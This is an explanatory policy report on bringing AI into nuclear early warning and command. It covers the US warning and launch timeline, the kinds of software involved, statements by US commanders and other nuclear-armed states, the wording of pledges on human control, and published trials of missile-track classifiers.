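# The Case for AI in Nuclear Early Warning and Command, and the Dispute over Its Risks

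## How nuclear warning and command work, and where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack on a nuclear-armed state, inform its leaders, and authenticate and carry their orders. Computers have done parts of this work since the 1950s. Nuclear-armed states are now considering how much artificial intelligence to add, above all machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of following rules written by people. Supporters expect more accurate warning, a clearer picture for leaders in a crisis, and command systems that keep working under attack. Critics fear that the same software could mislead people who have only minutes to check it. In 2025 France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against a United Nations resolution on AI in nuclear command because they thought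 it gave too little weight to the potential benefits.

Much in this dispute depends on where the software would sit in the system and how long anyone would have to question its output. The US system is the best documented, although much of it remains secret. Russia has a comparably large network that dates from the Cold War, China has a simpler one with less old hardware to replace, and India and Pakistan keep command close to their political centres, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

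The American system grew piece by piece. In 1957 the United States and Canada completed a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic to detect Soviet bombers. That same year the Soviet Union developed an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which those radars could not detect, so the Air Force built a second set of radars by 1961 and launched warning satellites in the 1970s. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the result as a patchwork. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that it now has some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon holds all of them to the "always/never" rule, under which a president's order must always get through and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. Many of the parts are old, and the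 Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and replacing them to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Because the replacement swaps analog equipment for digital, whether to use AI has become a practical question.

### From a launch to an order

A ballistic missile gives off the most heat in its first few minutes, while its engines burn. American infrared satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, detect the exhaust almost immediately. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces their data to three command centres. One belongs to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command in Colorado, and another to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. The third is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

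Before any officer looks at the data, software automatically generates an alert if a reading, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, exceeds a preset threshold, according to Saltini and colleagues. Officers at NORAD and Strategic Command then report how confident they are that missiles are heading for North America. Five large ground radars, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, provide the next check. They can detect missiles up to about 3,000 miles away, which for an intercontinental missile means roughly ten minutes after launch. They track each missile and estimate where it will land.

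Meanwhile, more people join the call. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that more senior people normally join as confidence grows, but that in a massive surprise attack officers would probably bring in the president at once. The head of Strategic Command explains the available strikes. Defence and military leaders may offer advice if they can be reached in time, but the president decides and needs nobody's agreement.

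A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries a case, the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president picks an option, or asks Strategic Command to devise another if there is time, and proves their identity with a code from a card, the "biscuit". The Pentagon centre turns the choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters that contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the message with codes in their own safes. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles once they are launched.

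If an attack destroyed the fixed command centres, aircraft could take over. One type serves as a flying substitute for the Pentagon centre, and another can relay orders to submarines and launch land-based missiles itself.

### The time budget

A missile from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), written by a former missile launch officer, gives the most detailed public account of what would happen in that time.

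| Minutes after Russian launch | Step, as Blair reconstructs it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the exhaust plume and transmit the data |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | On medium or high confidence, officers alert the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
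| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses and authenticates |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews verify the order, set targets and unlock missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to launch |

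On this schedule the president has about seven minutes to decide, and radar confirmation is still coming in for most of that time. A Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority reports that some analysts allow less than ten minutes. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* leaves "at best 2-3 minutes" after deducting the time needed to confirm the attack and launch the missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonproliferation organisation, calculates that warning and decision together can take at most 18 to 28 minutes, since launch procedures take two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. The estimates differ largely because analysts count different things as decision time, but none would let a leader examine a disputed warning at leisure.

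Missiles from a submarine near the American coast would take about half as long, some 15 minutes, and the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives the same figure. Blair's schedule covers only intercontinental missiles, but it allows a rough estimate for this case. About ten minutes pass before the president has heard the briefing, and five more between the president's choice and the first American missile leaving its silo. Together these steps take up the whole flight time. If warning teams reached the president at minute four, the earliest point Blair allows, about five minutes would remain, but launching all the silo-based missiles takes five minutes. The land-based missiles could hardly get away in time unless the president decided almost at once.

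This pressure applies only when, in a phrase Knight-Boyle borrows from the political scientist Peter Feaver, the military wakes up the president. There is no thirty-minute deadline when a president considers using nuclear weapons first or when a crisis builds over days.

### What the warning is for

The main technical protection against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and ground radar. A flash of reflected sunlight may resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it leaves no radar track. The published accounts disagree about how strict the practice is. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only after two independent sensors have detected a threat. In Blair's schedule, officers may call the president on satellite data alone,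 and Knight-Boyle adds that a president could order a launch before data from the ground radars arrive. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, another study for the Federation of American Scientists, also thinks satellite indications might be enough to wake the president. Dual phenomenology therefore seems to set a standard for confidence in the warning without preventing a launch order. It also limits what faster software can achieve. A program may classify a plume sooner, but radar cannot detect the missile until it comes within range. And if one program interpreted both streams of data, an error in that program could corrupt both checks.

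The minutes matter because of launch on warning, which means launching a retaliatory strike on evidence of an incoming attack, before it lands. Lewis calls this "launch under attack", but Hays keeps that term for a launch after the first detonations. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the idea appeared in a Strategic Air Command history of 1968 as an answer to Soviet submarine missiles. It entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Today it is an option that the president may decline, and Washington deliberately leaves unclear how it would respond to an attack. Critics point to several false warnings during the Cold War and argue that a president with vulnerable missiles on the ground faces pressure to launch them before they are destroyed. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders reply that the president can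 always wait, that nobody is likely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out Russian attack in the present climate, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The two sides disagree largely about whether a person in that position would wait.

Waiting is safer for a country that has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea provide most of this capability for the United States. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, an explainer on launch procedure, concludes that deterrence no longer requires the quick launch of land-based missiles, since an attacker cannot destroy the submarines in a first strike. The weakness in this argument is communications. A submarine that survives still has to receive the order over very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater only to a limited depth, and Cortino and Murphy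 note that experts frequently doubt whether the links built to survive a nuclear attack would do so. The Congressional Research Service similarly finds that the risk of an attack degrading the command system is a stronger reason to decide quickly than the risk of it destroying weapons.

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. Secure second-strike forces support it because an attacker would still suffer retaliation. Dependable warning and command also support it, since a government that trusts them has less reason to act early. But stability depends on what both sides believe, and military equipment can make an enemy's intentions hard to read. Hays points out that the American satellites that would carry nuclear orders mostly carry conventional military traffic. An enemy who jammed them to win a conventional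 battle might seem to be preparing for a nuclear one. Specialists call this overlap between nuclear and conventional systems entanglement.

### Three kinds of software

"AI in NC3" can refer to hand-written rules, machine-learning classifiers or large language models, which are very different systems to put between a sensor and a president.

With hand-written rules, an engineer specifies in advance what counts as a threat, such as a heat source above a certain intensity that moves along a ballistic path. The same input always gives the same output, and an investigator can trace an alert back to the rule that produced it. Such programs have been in use for decades. Hays describes a computer network that processed air-defence radar data in the 1950s, automated filtering of cluttered returns in the first missile-warning radars, and satellites that by the 1970s matched infrared signatures automatically.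 Missile early warning still relies on rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. They cite *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

A machine-learning classifier instead learns from examples. Developers label each one, for instance as "missile plume" or "sunlight on cloud", and a training program adjusts thousands or millions of numerical weights until the classifier separates the two groups. Given a new reading, the classifier returns a category and usually a score. It can pick up patterns that no engineer would have thought to write down. But nobody can read the rule it applies from its weights, and its accuracy may drop on readings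 unlike any of the examples.

Public sources offer stronger evidence of machine learning in tools that support nuclear warning than in the warning chain itself. Mishra and Reiner's best example is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. It helps operators notice activity sooner, which is a different task from judging whether an infrared track is a missile. They also list image analysis that monitors mobile launchers and submarines, and programs that predict equipment failures. Some of their evidence comes from general military research, including Army experiments unconnected with nuclear command. Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency has tested algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered conditions, and describes exploratory work on separating real threats from space debris or solar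 reflections. According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots. Developers train them on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they can summarise reports, answer questions or draft options in ordinary prose. Their errors read as smoothly as their correct answers. There is less public evidence of their use in NC3 than there is for other kinds of AI. Saltini and colleagues cite a 2025 agreement under which researchers with security clearances at three US nuclear weapons laboratories test OpenAI's models, and a classified project in which Anthropic and the government evaluate its Claude model in the nuclear domain. They infer that advanced AI is very probably already being integrated into NC3. This goes well beyond the evidence, because the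 laboratories design and maintain weapons and do not run the warning network or transmit orders. Mishra and Reiner write that language-processing software is often used to analyse communications in NC3, but they name no such system. SIPRI lists unreliable output among the factors that could slow adoption.

A classified program may leave no public trace, and some published claims about AI in NC3 are guesses from procurement documents. For example, Saltini and colleagues expect AI in the next version of a Navy data link, but acknowledge that its manufacturer does not mention AI.

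### The four tasks

Proponents claim benefits for four tasks, and the time available differs greatly from one to the next.

Detecting an attack takes roughly the first fifteen minutes in Blair's schedule. The proposal is to use AI to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster and with fewer mistakes. Hays expects better data from a well-designed system to leave time for longer discussion among more people. A mistake at this stage could produce a false alarm or a missed attack. Blair thinks an attack could already be missed, because stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection for their entire flight.

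Situational awareness means knowing what all sides' forces are doing before and during a crisis. Building it can take weeks. Analysts look for signs such as missile launchers leaving their garrisons, unusual supply movements or a change in diplomatic language, and they have far more material than they can read. Mishra and Reiner describe statistical tools that would estimate how likely different developments are and how uncertain each estimate is. Of the four tasks, this one is most like ordinary military intelligence, where the Pentagon has used machine learning since 2017, when it launched Project Maven to analyse surveillance data.

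Decision support covers tools that summarise information, compare options or model consequences for the human who decides. The need for such help was clear when President Carter found the book of strike options too dense for a quick decision, and officials cut it down to a short menu. Hays imagines something like a war game that runs in near real time and estimates how an adversary would react to each American move. Saltini and colleagues foresee software that also recommends courses of action within moments and continuously re-ranks targets, while commanders make the final choice. Strategic Command already devises new strike options during a crisis, and lawyers and planners review each one before it reaches the president. Software that produced options faster would shorten that work only if the reviewers could keep up.

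The last task is resilience, which means keeping the command system working, or restoring it, when it is damaged, jammed, hacked or faulty. This work goes on every day, and the thirty-minute limit applies only once an attack comes. Machine learning might predict which antenna will fail next, flag an intruder in a network, or route a message around a broken link faster than an operator could. Hays ranks predictive maintenance among the low-risk uses of AI. Automatic rerouting ranks as riskier, because a network that reorganised itself in a crisis could cut off someone who needed to be connected.

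## What nuclear-armed states want from AI, and what they rule out

Most nuclear-armed governments have published more about what they will not let AI do in nuclear command than about what they want from it. The United States has been the most open about its aims, mainly through General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command from December 2022 to December 2025, and Admiral Richard Correll, his deputy and successor.

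### The American case

In *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) told defence intelligence officials in Omaha that his command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" to help leaders respond to complex situations quickly. He wanted staff to avoid entering data by hand as far as possible and to let software analyse and display it. He warned that leaders without common, trusted data might have to make decisions using incomplete or even contradictory information. He also said that AI would inform decisions but must never make them.

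*AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2024) reports that Cotton cited growing threats, an overwhelming flow of sensor data and cybersecurity as reasons for wanting AI, and said it could give leaders more "decision space". That phrase is not in the command's transcript of the speech, in which Cotton talks about "decision advantage" and staying ahead of adversaries "by enabling faster and better decisions".

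Decision space is the time a leader has to think, while decision advantage is an edge over an opponent, which a commander can gain by acting first. If software shortened the assessment of an attack by three minutes, a president could use those minutes to question the warning, or the military could plan to launch three minutes sooner. Only questioning the warning makes a mistaken launch less likely, and the software does not determine which use a government will choose.

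Some people took the speech to mean that Cotton wanted AI to make nuclear decisions. Three weeks later he rejected that reading at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the CSIS transcript, *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), he jokes that Strategic Command has no WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*, and never will. He wanted AI for planning, handling intelligence and surveillance products, and keeping track of his own forces. He argued that without it his staff would go on losing terabytes of data they couldn't process. He also wanted to give a president options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours.

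That example fits a crisis that builds over days. In a surprise attack nobody has a couple of hours, so the president would normally choose from options that planners prepared long before. If software cut the work to a couple of minutes, planners might be able to prepare new options even during a surprise attack, provided that people could review each one quickly enough.

Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) reports that Cotton's plans depend on first bringing the command's data together, and that he admitted it still had "a long way to go". The data come in incompatible formats, and new systems wait a long time for the security approval they need to operate. He asked for research into how the effects of AI models might cascade, how models might behave unexpectedly, and what happens when AI enters nuclear decisions indirectly. At CSIS he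 added that he had issued a document on what his command may and may not do with AI, but he did not describe its contents.

Correll has used much of the same language. In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* before his confirmation in 2025, he promised to explore "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for NC3, a phrase Cotton had used in Omaha. Yet none of his eleven answers on NC3 mentions AI. He was more specific about early warning. He wanted to add live data from "non-traditional sensors" to the existing warning network to give commanders more accurate warnings, which would also increase the volume of data that Cotton wanted AI to handle. When he took command, he spoke of turning "data advantage" into "decision advantage" and that into an advantage in war, according to Air & Space Forces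 Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*.

By August 2026 the STRATCOM chief was focusing on adversaries' use of AI. In a speech covered by Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026), he warned that they could use the most capable models to strengthen cyberattacks, mass-produce convincing disinformation, and support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks". American leaders would have to know which information to trust while opponents tried to distort it. GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he also called for protecting the integrity of information used in operational decisions. His warning could justify using more AI to detect forged or corrupted data, or using less, since every model that reads outside data gives an attacker another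 system to deceive.

### Five reasons and the tasks they support

The two commanders give five main reasons for modernising NC3 or bringing AI into it, and each bears on different parts of the work.

| Reason | How the commanders put it | Tasks it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing systems | Equipment from the 1960s cannot diagnose its own faults as a modern car can (Cotton) | Resilience |
| Data volume | Staff lose information that they have no capacity to process (Cotton) | Attack detection, situational awareness |
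| Cyber threats | Adversaries may attack or manipulate NC3 (Cotton, Correll) | Resilience |
| Faster missiles | Russia, China and North Korea are developing hypersonic weapons (Correll) | Attack detection, decision support |
| Two large nuclear rivals | The United States must deter Russia and China at the same time (Cotton, Correll) | Situational awareness, decision support |

Data volume is the best argument for machine learning in particular, because classifiers are good at sorting large amounts of data by pattern. The benefit is most plausible in situational awareness, where analysts may have days to check what the software flags.

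The equipment's age is a reason to replace it, but the new equipment need not contain machine learning. Cotton, whose argument was about maintenance, said that a modern car finds many of its own faults, while crews maintaining weapons from the 1960s still look for faults by hand. New digital equipment could also record faults, and software could learn from those records to predict breakdowns.

Correll told senators that cybersecurity could not be an afterthought in modernisation, and he credited much of the previous two years' progress to money Congress had set aside for cybersecurity. Neither commander described an AI tool for this work. Such a tool might detect an intruder sooner, but it would also need to be defended.

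Hypersonic weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course inside the atmosphere. Because they fly lower than ballistic missiles, ground radars pick them up later. Any time that software saves might therefore only make up for the warning time lost to these weapons.

The rise of a second large rival gives analysts and planners more work. Cotton expected China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. Correll worried that hostile states might act together, which would force planners to prepare for one opponent while still deterring another.

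### What the other nuclear powers want

The fullest open survey for Russia and China is now several years old. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues carried it out at CNA, an American research organisation, for the US State Department, and published it as *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023). They searched sources in English, Russian and Mandarin and finished their inventory of AI uses in 2022. They then held two workshops where nuclear and AI experts considered how the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals might interact around 2035.

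Russia's General Staff expects leading powers to use AI extensively in future wars, and it fears that improved American weapons will endanger Russia's second-strike capability. McDonnell and colleagues inferred that Moscow would want AI to combine data from sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space more quickly, giving leaders more time to decide. They thought it would probably also want better information for commanders, stronger missile defence and more accurate weapons. Russian military writers are also wary of exaggerated claims about AI, and warn that an adversary could attack through such systems or that design errors could damage Russia's own forces.

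In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and its military expects AI to dominate what its writers call "intelligent warfare". But McDonnell and colleagues found very little in authoritative Chinese sources about AI in China's own nuclear operations. They inferred China's likely goals, including quicker decisions, more precise targeting and better simulation of nuclear effects, from the leadership's enthusiasm for AI, its tight control of nuclear forces and its wish to keep up with the United States. Chinese academics do write about the danger that other countries' AI might pose to China, but neither their work nor these inferences are strong evidence of what Beijing intends to build.

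The British and French governments have said less than the Americans. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements on human control, none of which describes a specific use. Britain's Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 promises human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which allows for AI in those systems without confirming that they use any. Both governments opposed the 2025 UN resolution on the grounds that it neglected AI's benefits, but they have said little about which benefits they expect, and this weakens their case.

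For India and Pakistan the same collection contains only statements of principle. It has nothing at all from Israel or North Korea.

### From stated aims to systems in use

McDonnell and colleagues separated aims stated in speeches from working systems, which are much stronger evidence. They rated each possible use of AI on a scale from "doable" through "exploring" and "pursuing" to "implemented", with a further label for uses that a state had tried and dropped. They also estimated how likely each rating was to be right. They defined AI broadly, as any computer doing work that people commonly associate with intelligence, including the air-defence network of the 1950s, so "implemented" often refers to systems that run on hand-written rules.

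The table combines their ratings with what the two American commanders have said since.

| State | Aims, stated or inferred | Work under way | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More time for leaders, quicker planning, better use of data | Decision-support tools (Cotton); probably exploring language software to help analysts judge the risk of aggression | Rule-based merging of sensor data for warning and command centres |
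| Russia | Faster warning, better information for commanders | Very likely adding AI to missile-warning radars | Almost certainly modelling of the military and political situation; automation that could retarget missiles quickly |
| China | Keeping up with rivals, quicker decisions | Almost certainly pursuing AI for a shared picture of the battlefield; roughly even odds of pursuing it for early warning | No confirmed use in early warning |
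| United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan | Not set out in their statements on human control | Not described there | Not described there |

The funding is harder to trace. Cotton described tools in development without naming a programme or a budget. Correll singled out only cybersecurity funding in his answers on NC3. He also mentioned "AI-ready" software to give commanders a fuller picture of radio and radar signals, but that project serves military operations generally. McDonnell and colleagues could not tell whether the American warning systems in use had gone beyond rule-based automation.

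An earlier inventory described the AI of its time as "intrinsically narrow and brittle", which was fair for image classifiers. The large language models of 2026 handle a very wide range of tasks, so "narrow" no longer fits, although their answers can still be unreliable. Official attitudes have also shifted. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and wanted AI throughout the department, named nuclear command as the one area that gave him pause. Five years later the officer responsible for American nuclear forces was publicly arguing for AI in nuclear command, though only in supporting roles. In December 2021 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, wanted AI to form part of a "security equation" in talks with Washington, but those talks stopped with the war in Ukraine.

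Their judgement on risk has held up better than their inventory. They could not say whether AI would make nuclear operations safer or more dangerous overall, because that depends heavily on what each country builds and how. They listed extra decision time as a possible benefit and reduced decision time as a danger. They were also unsure whether AI in planning and decision support would increase or reduce the risk.

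Part of the danger is that a model for nuclear operations would learn mostly from peacetime data, because crises and wars are rare. The same event can mean something quite different in a crisis or war. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a decision-support program that has learned to treat a massive cyberattack as possible grounds for a nuclear response. In a war that had already killed thousands, an enemy who chose a cyberattack over a missile strike might be trying to de-escalate, and the program could miss this. In another example, headquarters loses contact with several warning sensors because of a technical fault, and the software reports a likely attack.

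### What the promises of human control cover

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Seven nuclear-armed states have since made or supported a statement of this kind. The Arms Control Association calls this a "broad but loose consensus". The statements differ in how much of the chain from sensor to launch they cover.

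| Date | Who | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Information, decision and execution |
| October 2022 | United States, Nuclear Posture Review | a human "in the loop" for all such critical actions | Information, decision and execution |
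| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress, in the defence act | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
| November 2025 | China | humans take "the ultimate responsibility"; weapons stay under human control | Responsibility and weapons |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decision |
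| May 2026 | United States, Trump administration | a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing decisions | Information, decision and execution |
| 2026 | Russia | human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not specified |

Even on the narrowest reading, each text rules out a machine that decides by itself to start a nuclear war. This matters because some analysts have wanted to go a long way in that direction. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American "dead hand", an AI-based command system that would speed up wartime decisions as attack times shrank. In an exchange summarised by McDonnell and colleagues, Luke O'Brien replied that letting AI decide would be a "recipe for disaster" because an enemy could destroy sensors early in a war and leave the system with too little data.

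The exact wording of these commitments would matter if a leader, fearing a surprise attack, switched on a system set to launch under certain conditions. The leader could argue that a human had made the decision, as the Biden-Xi statement requires. The American law would still be an obstacle, because it calls for human action when the order is carried out. Russia's position on such systems is unclear. Its military writers insist that humans remain in the loop, but questions persist about Perimetr, a retaliatory system that reportedly allows some automated operation. Human judgment might still count as having a "decisive role" if a person turned Perimetr on and then had nothing more to do.

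In section 1638 of the act, Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action in carrying out the president's decisions. That principle does not cover the warnings and summaries the president uses to make those decisions.

The executive branch has promised more. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review required human involvement in every action "critical to" informing a decision. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 drops that qualifier and adds "in all cases". The new wording could mean that a person must take part in every step of informing the president, or it could set the much weaker requirement that one person take part somewhere in the process.

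Pakistan's commitment is less clear. Its submission to the UN supported the principle of human control over nuclear use and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. Under the Nonproliferation Treaty, that term covers only the five recognised powers, which do not include Pakistan. Pakistan also endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which uses the broad formula on informing and executing.

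### Control over the decision and control over the information

A promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons does not restrict AI in the steps before that decision. For example, an infrared satellite might detect several heat sources. One program discards those it classifies as reflected sunlight, another merges the rest with radar data and scores the likelihood of an attack, and a third writes a summary for the officer on duty, who reports high confidence to the president that an attack is under way. The president then decides freely. This would meet the terms of the Biden-Xi statement, even if software had made every judgement about what the president was told.

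The promise to control actions "critical to informing" a decision also covers earlier steps, so it appears to apply to this case. Whether it does in practice depends on the quoted phrase, which is undefined. The officer's report is clearly a critical action, and a human performed it. But the officer never saw the readings that the first program discarded, and it is unclear whether discarding them was a critical action and, if so, who controlled it.

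Existing early-warning systems already use rule-based software to filter sensor data. Governments that made the 2022 promise of human control must therefore think either that this filtering is not critical or that people control it indirectly. The second view is reasonable for hand-written rules, which people can read and change, but weaker for a trained classifier. A government could replace the rules with a classifier and still formally keep its promise, with much less human control.

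The phrase "human in the loop" does not help much with AI used in nuclear assessments. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the Arms Control Association quotes, requires a human operator to select specific targets and authorise an attack on them. That makes sense for a weapon, but it doesn't specify who must select the data in an assessment, how much of the original evidence an officer must be able to see, or how long the officer must have to look at it. Cotton's request for research on AI that indirectly influences nuclear decisions suggests that the military sees this problem too.

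The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that agreeing that humans must order a launch distracts attention from how AI across the command system could give leaders false confidence in what they know. Annett and Giordano make a related objection about warfare in general in *Synthesized Command & Control*. If a human makes only the final choice, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave few real options. They concede that requiring human approval at every step would restore control but lose the speed for which commanders wanted AI.

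During an attack, each extra human approval uses up minutes that the president needs, but in the weeks before one, an analyst can check a program's sources with little delay. A government could therefore demand much stricter human control over intelligence assessments than over the processing of radar tracks, but none of the published commitments makes this distinction.

A more precise international rule is not close either. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on applying the principle. Russia objects to some of the terms that such talks would probably need. In its comments to the UN in December 2024, it opposed including "meaningful human control" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" in international agreements because international law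 does not clearly define them. This complaint is fair, though it applies equally to Russia's own term, "decisive role". But a rule on how far AI may shape a warning would have to refer to something like reliability and traceability, because an officer who cannot trace a warning back to the sensor readings has little control over it.

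## Detecting and classifying an attack

Officers on a warning watch must decide whether a sudden source of heat is a missile and, if so, whether it is part of an attack on their country. Software can help a lot in identifying a missile, because that mostly means comparing physical measurements with earlier ones. Whether a launch is an attack also depends on where the missile is heading, how many others are in the air, and what the governments involved have been doing.

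Computers have made the physical comparison for decades. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* that American satellites compared the infrared signature (heat pattern) of a burning rocket motor with signatures from earlier Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar patterns. The system had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming officers with irrelevant readings, a balance the senators called "a continuing problem".

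### From a reading to an alert

The input to a trained classifier is a track, a series of readings that seem to come from one object. An infrared track shows the source's movement and its brightness over time. Radar adds more exact positions and speeds, from which a program can calculate the launch point and the likely impact point.

Developers can train an AI system on real launches from missile tests and conventional wars, and on harmless examples from reflections and sensor glitches, but they have to fill the gaps with simulation. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, expect that developers would need physical models of rocket combustion to produce signatures for newer or less tested missiles.

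Someone then has to set the score above which the classifier issues an alert. A low threshold catches nearly every missile but also flags many reflections, while a high one flags fewer reflections but may miss a missile with a faint plume. A better classifier makes this tradeoff less severe because its scores for missiles and reflections overlap less.

The right threshold for raising the alert depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If p is the chance that a track is an attack, M the harm of missing a real attack and F the harm of a false alarm, raising the alert is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. If missing an attack is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the alert is worth raising once p passes about 1%. But p is hard to estimate. Signal theorists of the 1950s worked out how to set an optimal threshold, but their method assumes that the probabilities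 of what noise and real signals look like are fixed and known. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which revisits Pearl Harbor, rejects that assumption as impractical for intelligence warning and has analysts revise their estimate as each signal arrives.

The harm of a false alarm also depends on what officers do next, and the American system has long had several levels of response. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and 78 about possible threats to North America. Over 1979 and the first half of 1980, four alerts reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None ever reached the missile attack conference, which brings in the president. A program that clears obvious reflections off a duty officer's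 screen therefore needs less proof that it works than one whose score goes to the president. But if it wrongly cleared a missile, every later check of that satellite's data would miss the missile too.

### Published tests

The closest thing to a public result from a working nuclear warning system comes from the US Space Force. According to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), its personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. This implies only five or six real events a month. A team led by Anita McCorvey, who directs support for the warning satellites, proposed a classifier that uses dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude, to separate real events from false ones. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones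 and discarded no real events.

If it performed as well in service, the operators' load would fall to about 45 tracks a day and they could examine each one more closely, but about 240 false tracks would remain for every real one. The false tracks are also mistakes about whether something is a missile at all, and hardly any of them would have become a warning of attack.

The record on real events is harder to judge because the announcement doesn't say how many the trial included. If the trial had the same mix of tracks as daily operations, it included only about 80. A classifier that caught all 80 could still have a true miss rate of almost 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The trial may have included more real events, which would make the result stronger.

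The software was due to enter service by early 2025. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* identified Northrop Grumman as the developer and also gave 2025 as the date. In September 2025, a warning squadron in Colorado accepted a new data-processing system for the satellites. Space Operations Command said the system improved the speed and accuracy of missile warning, but it is unclear whether it includes the classifier.

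Academic studies have published more of their method but used less realistic data. Dichter's *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, a 2021 paper with Air Force funding, used altitude and speed readings from the public webcasts of 122 space launches. The program compares a new track with each stored launch, stretching or compressing the timing to get the best fit, and classifies it by a vote among the three closest matches. In each of 100,000 trials, Dichter removed one launch from the collection and gave the program a segment of it lasting up to 30 seconds. The program got the rocket's maker wrong in about 12% of trials and its destination wrong in another 12%. It did much better on suborbital flights, which most resemble a ballistic missile's, recognising them 98% of the time from a single observation and every time after 20 seconds.

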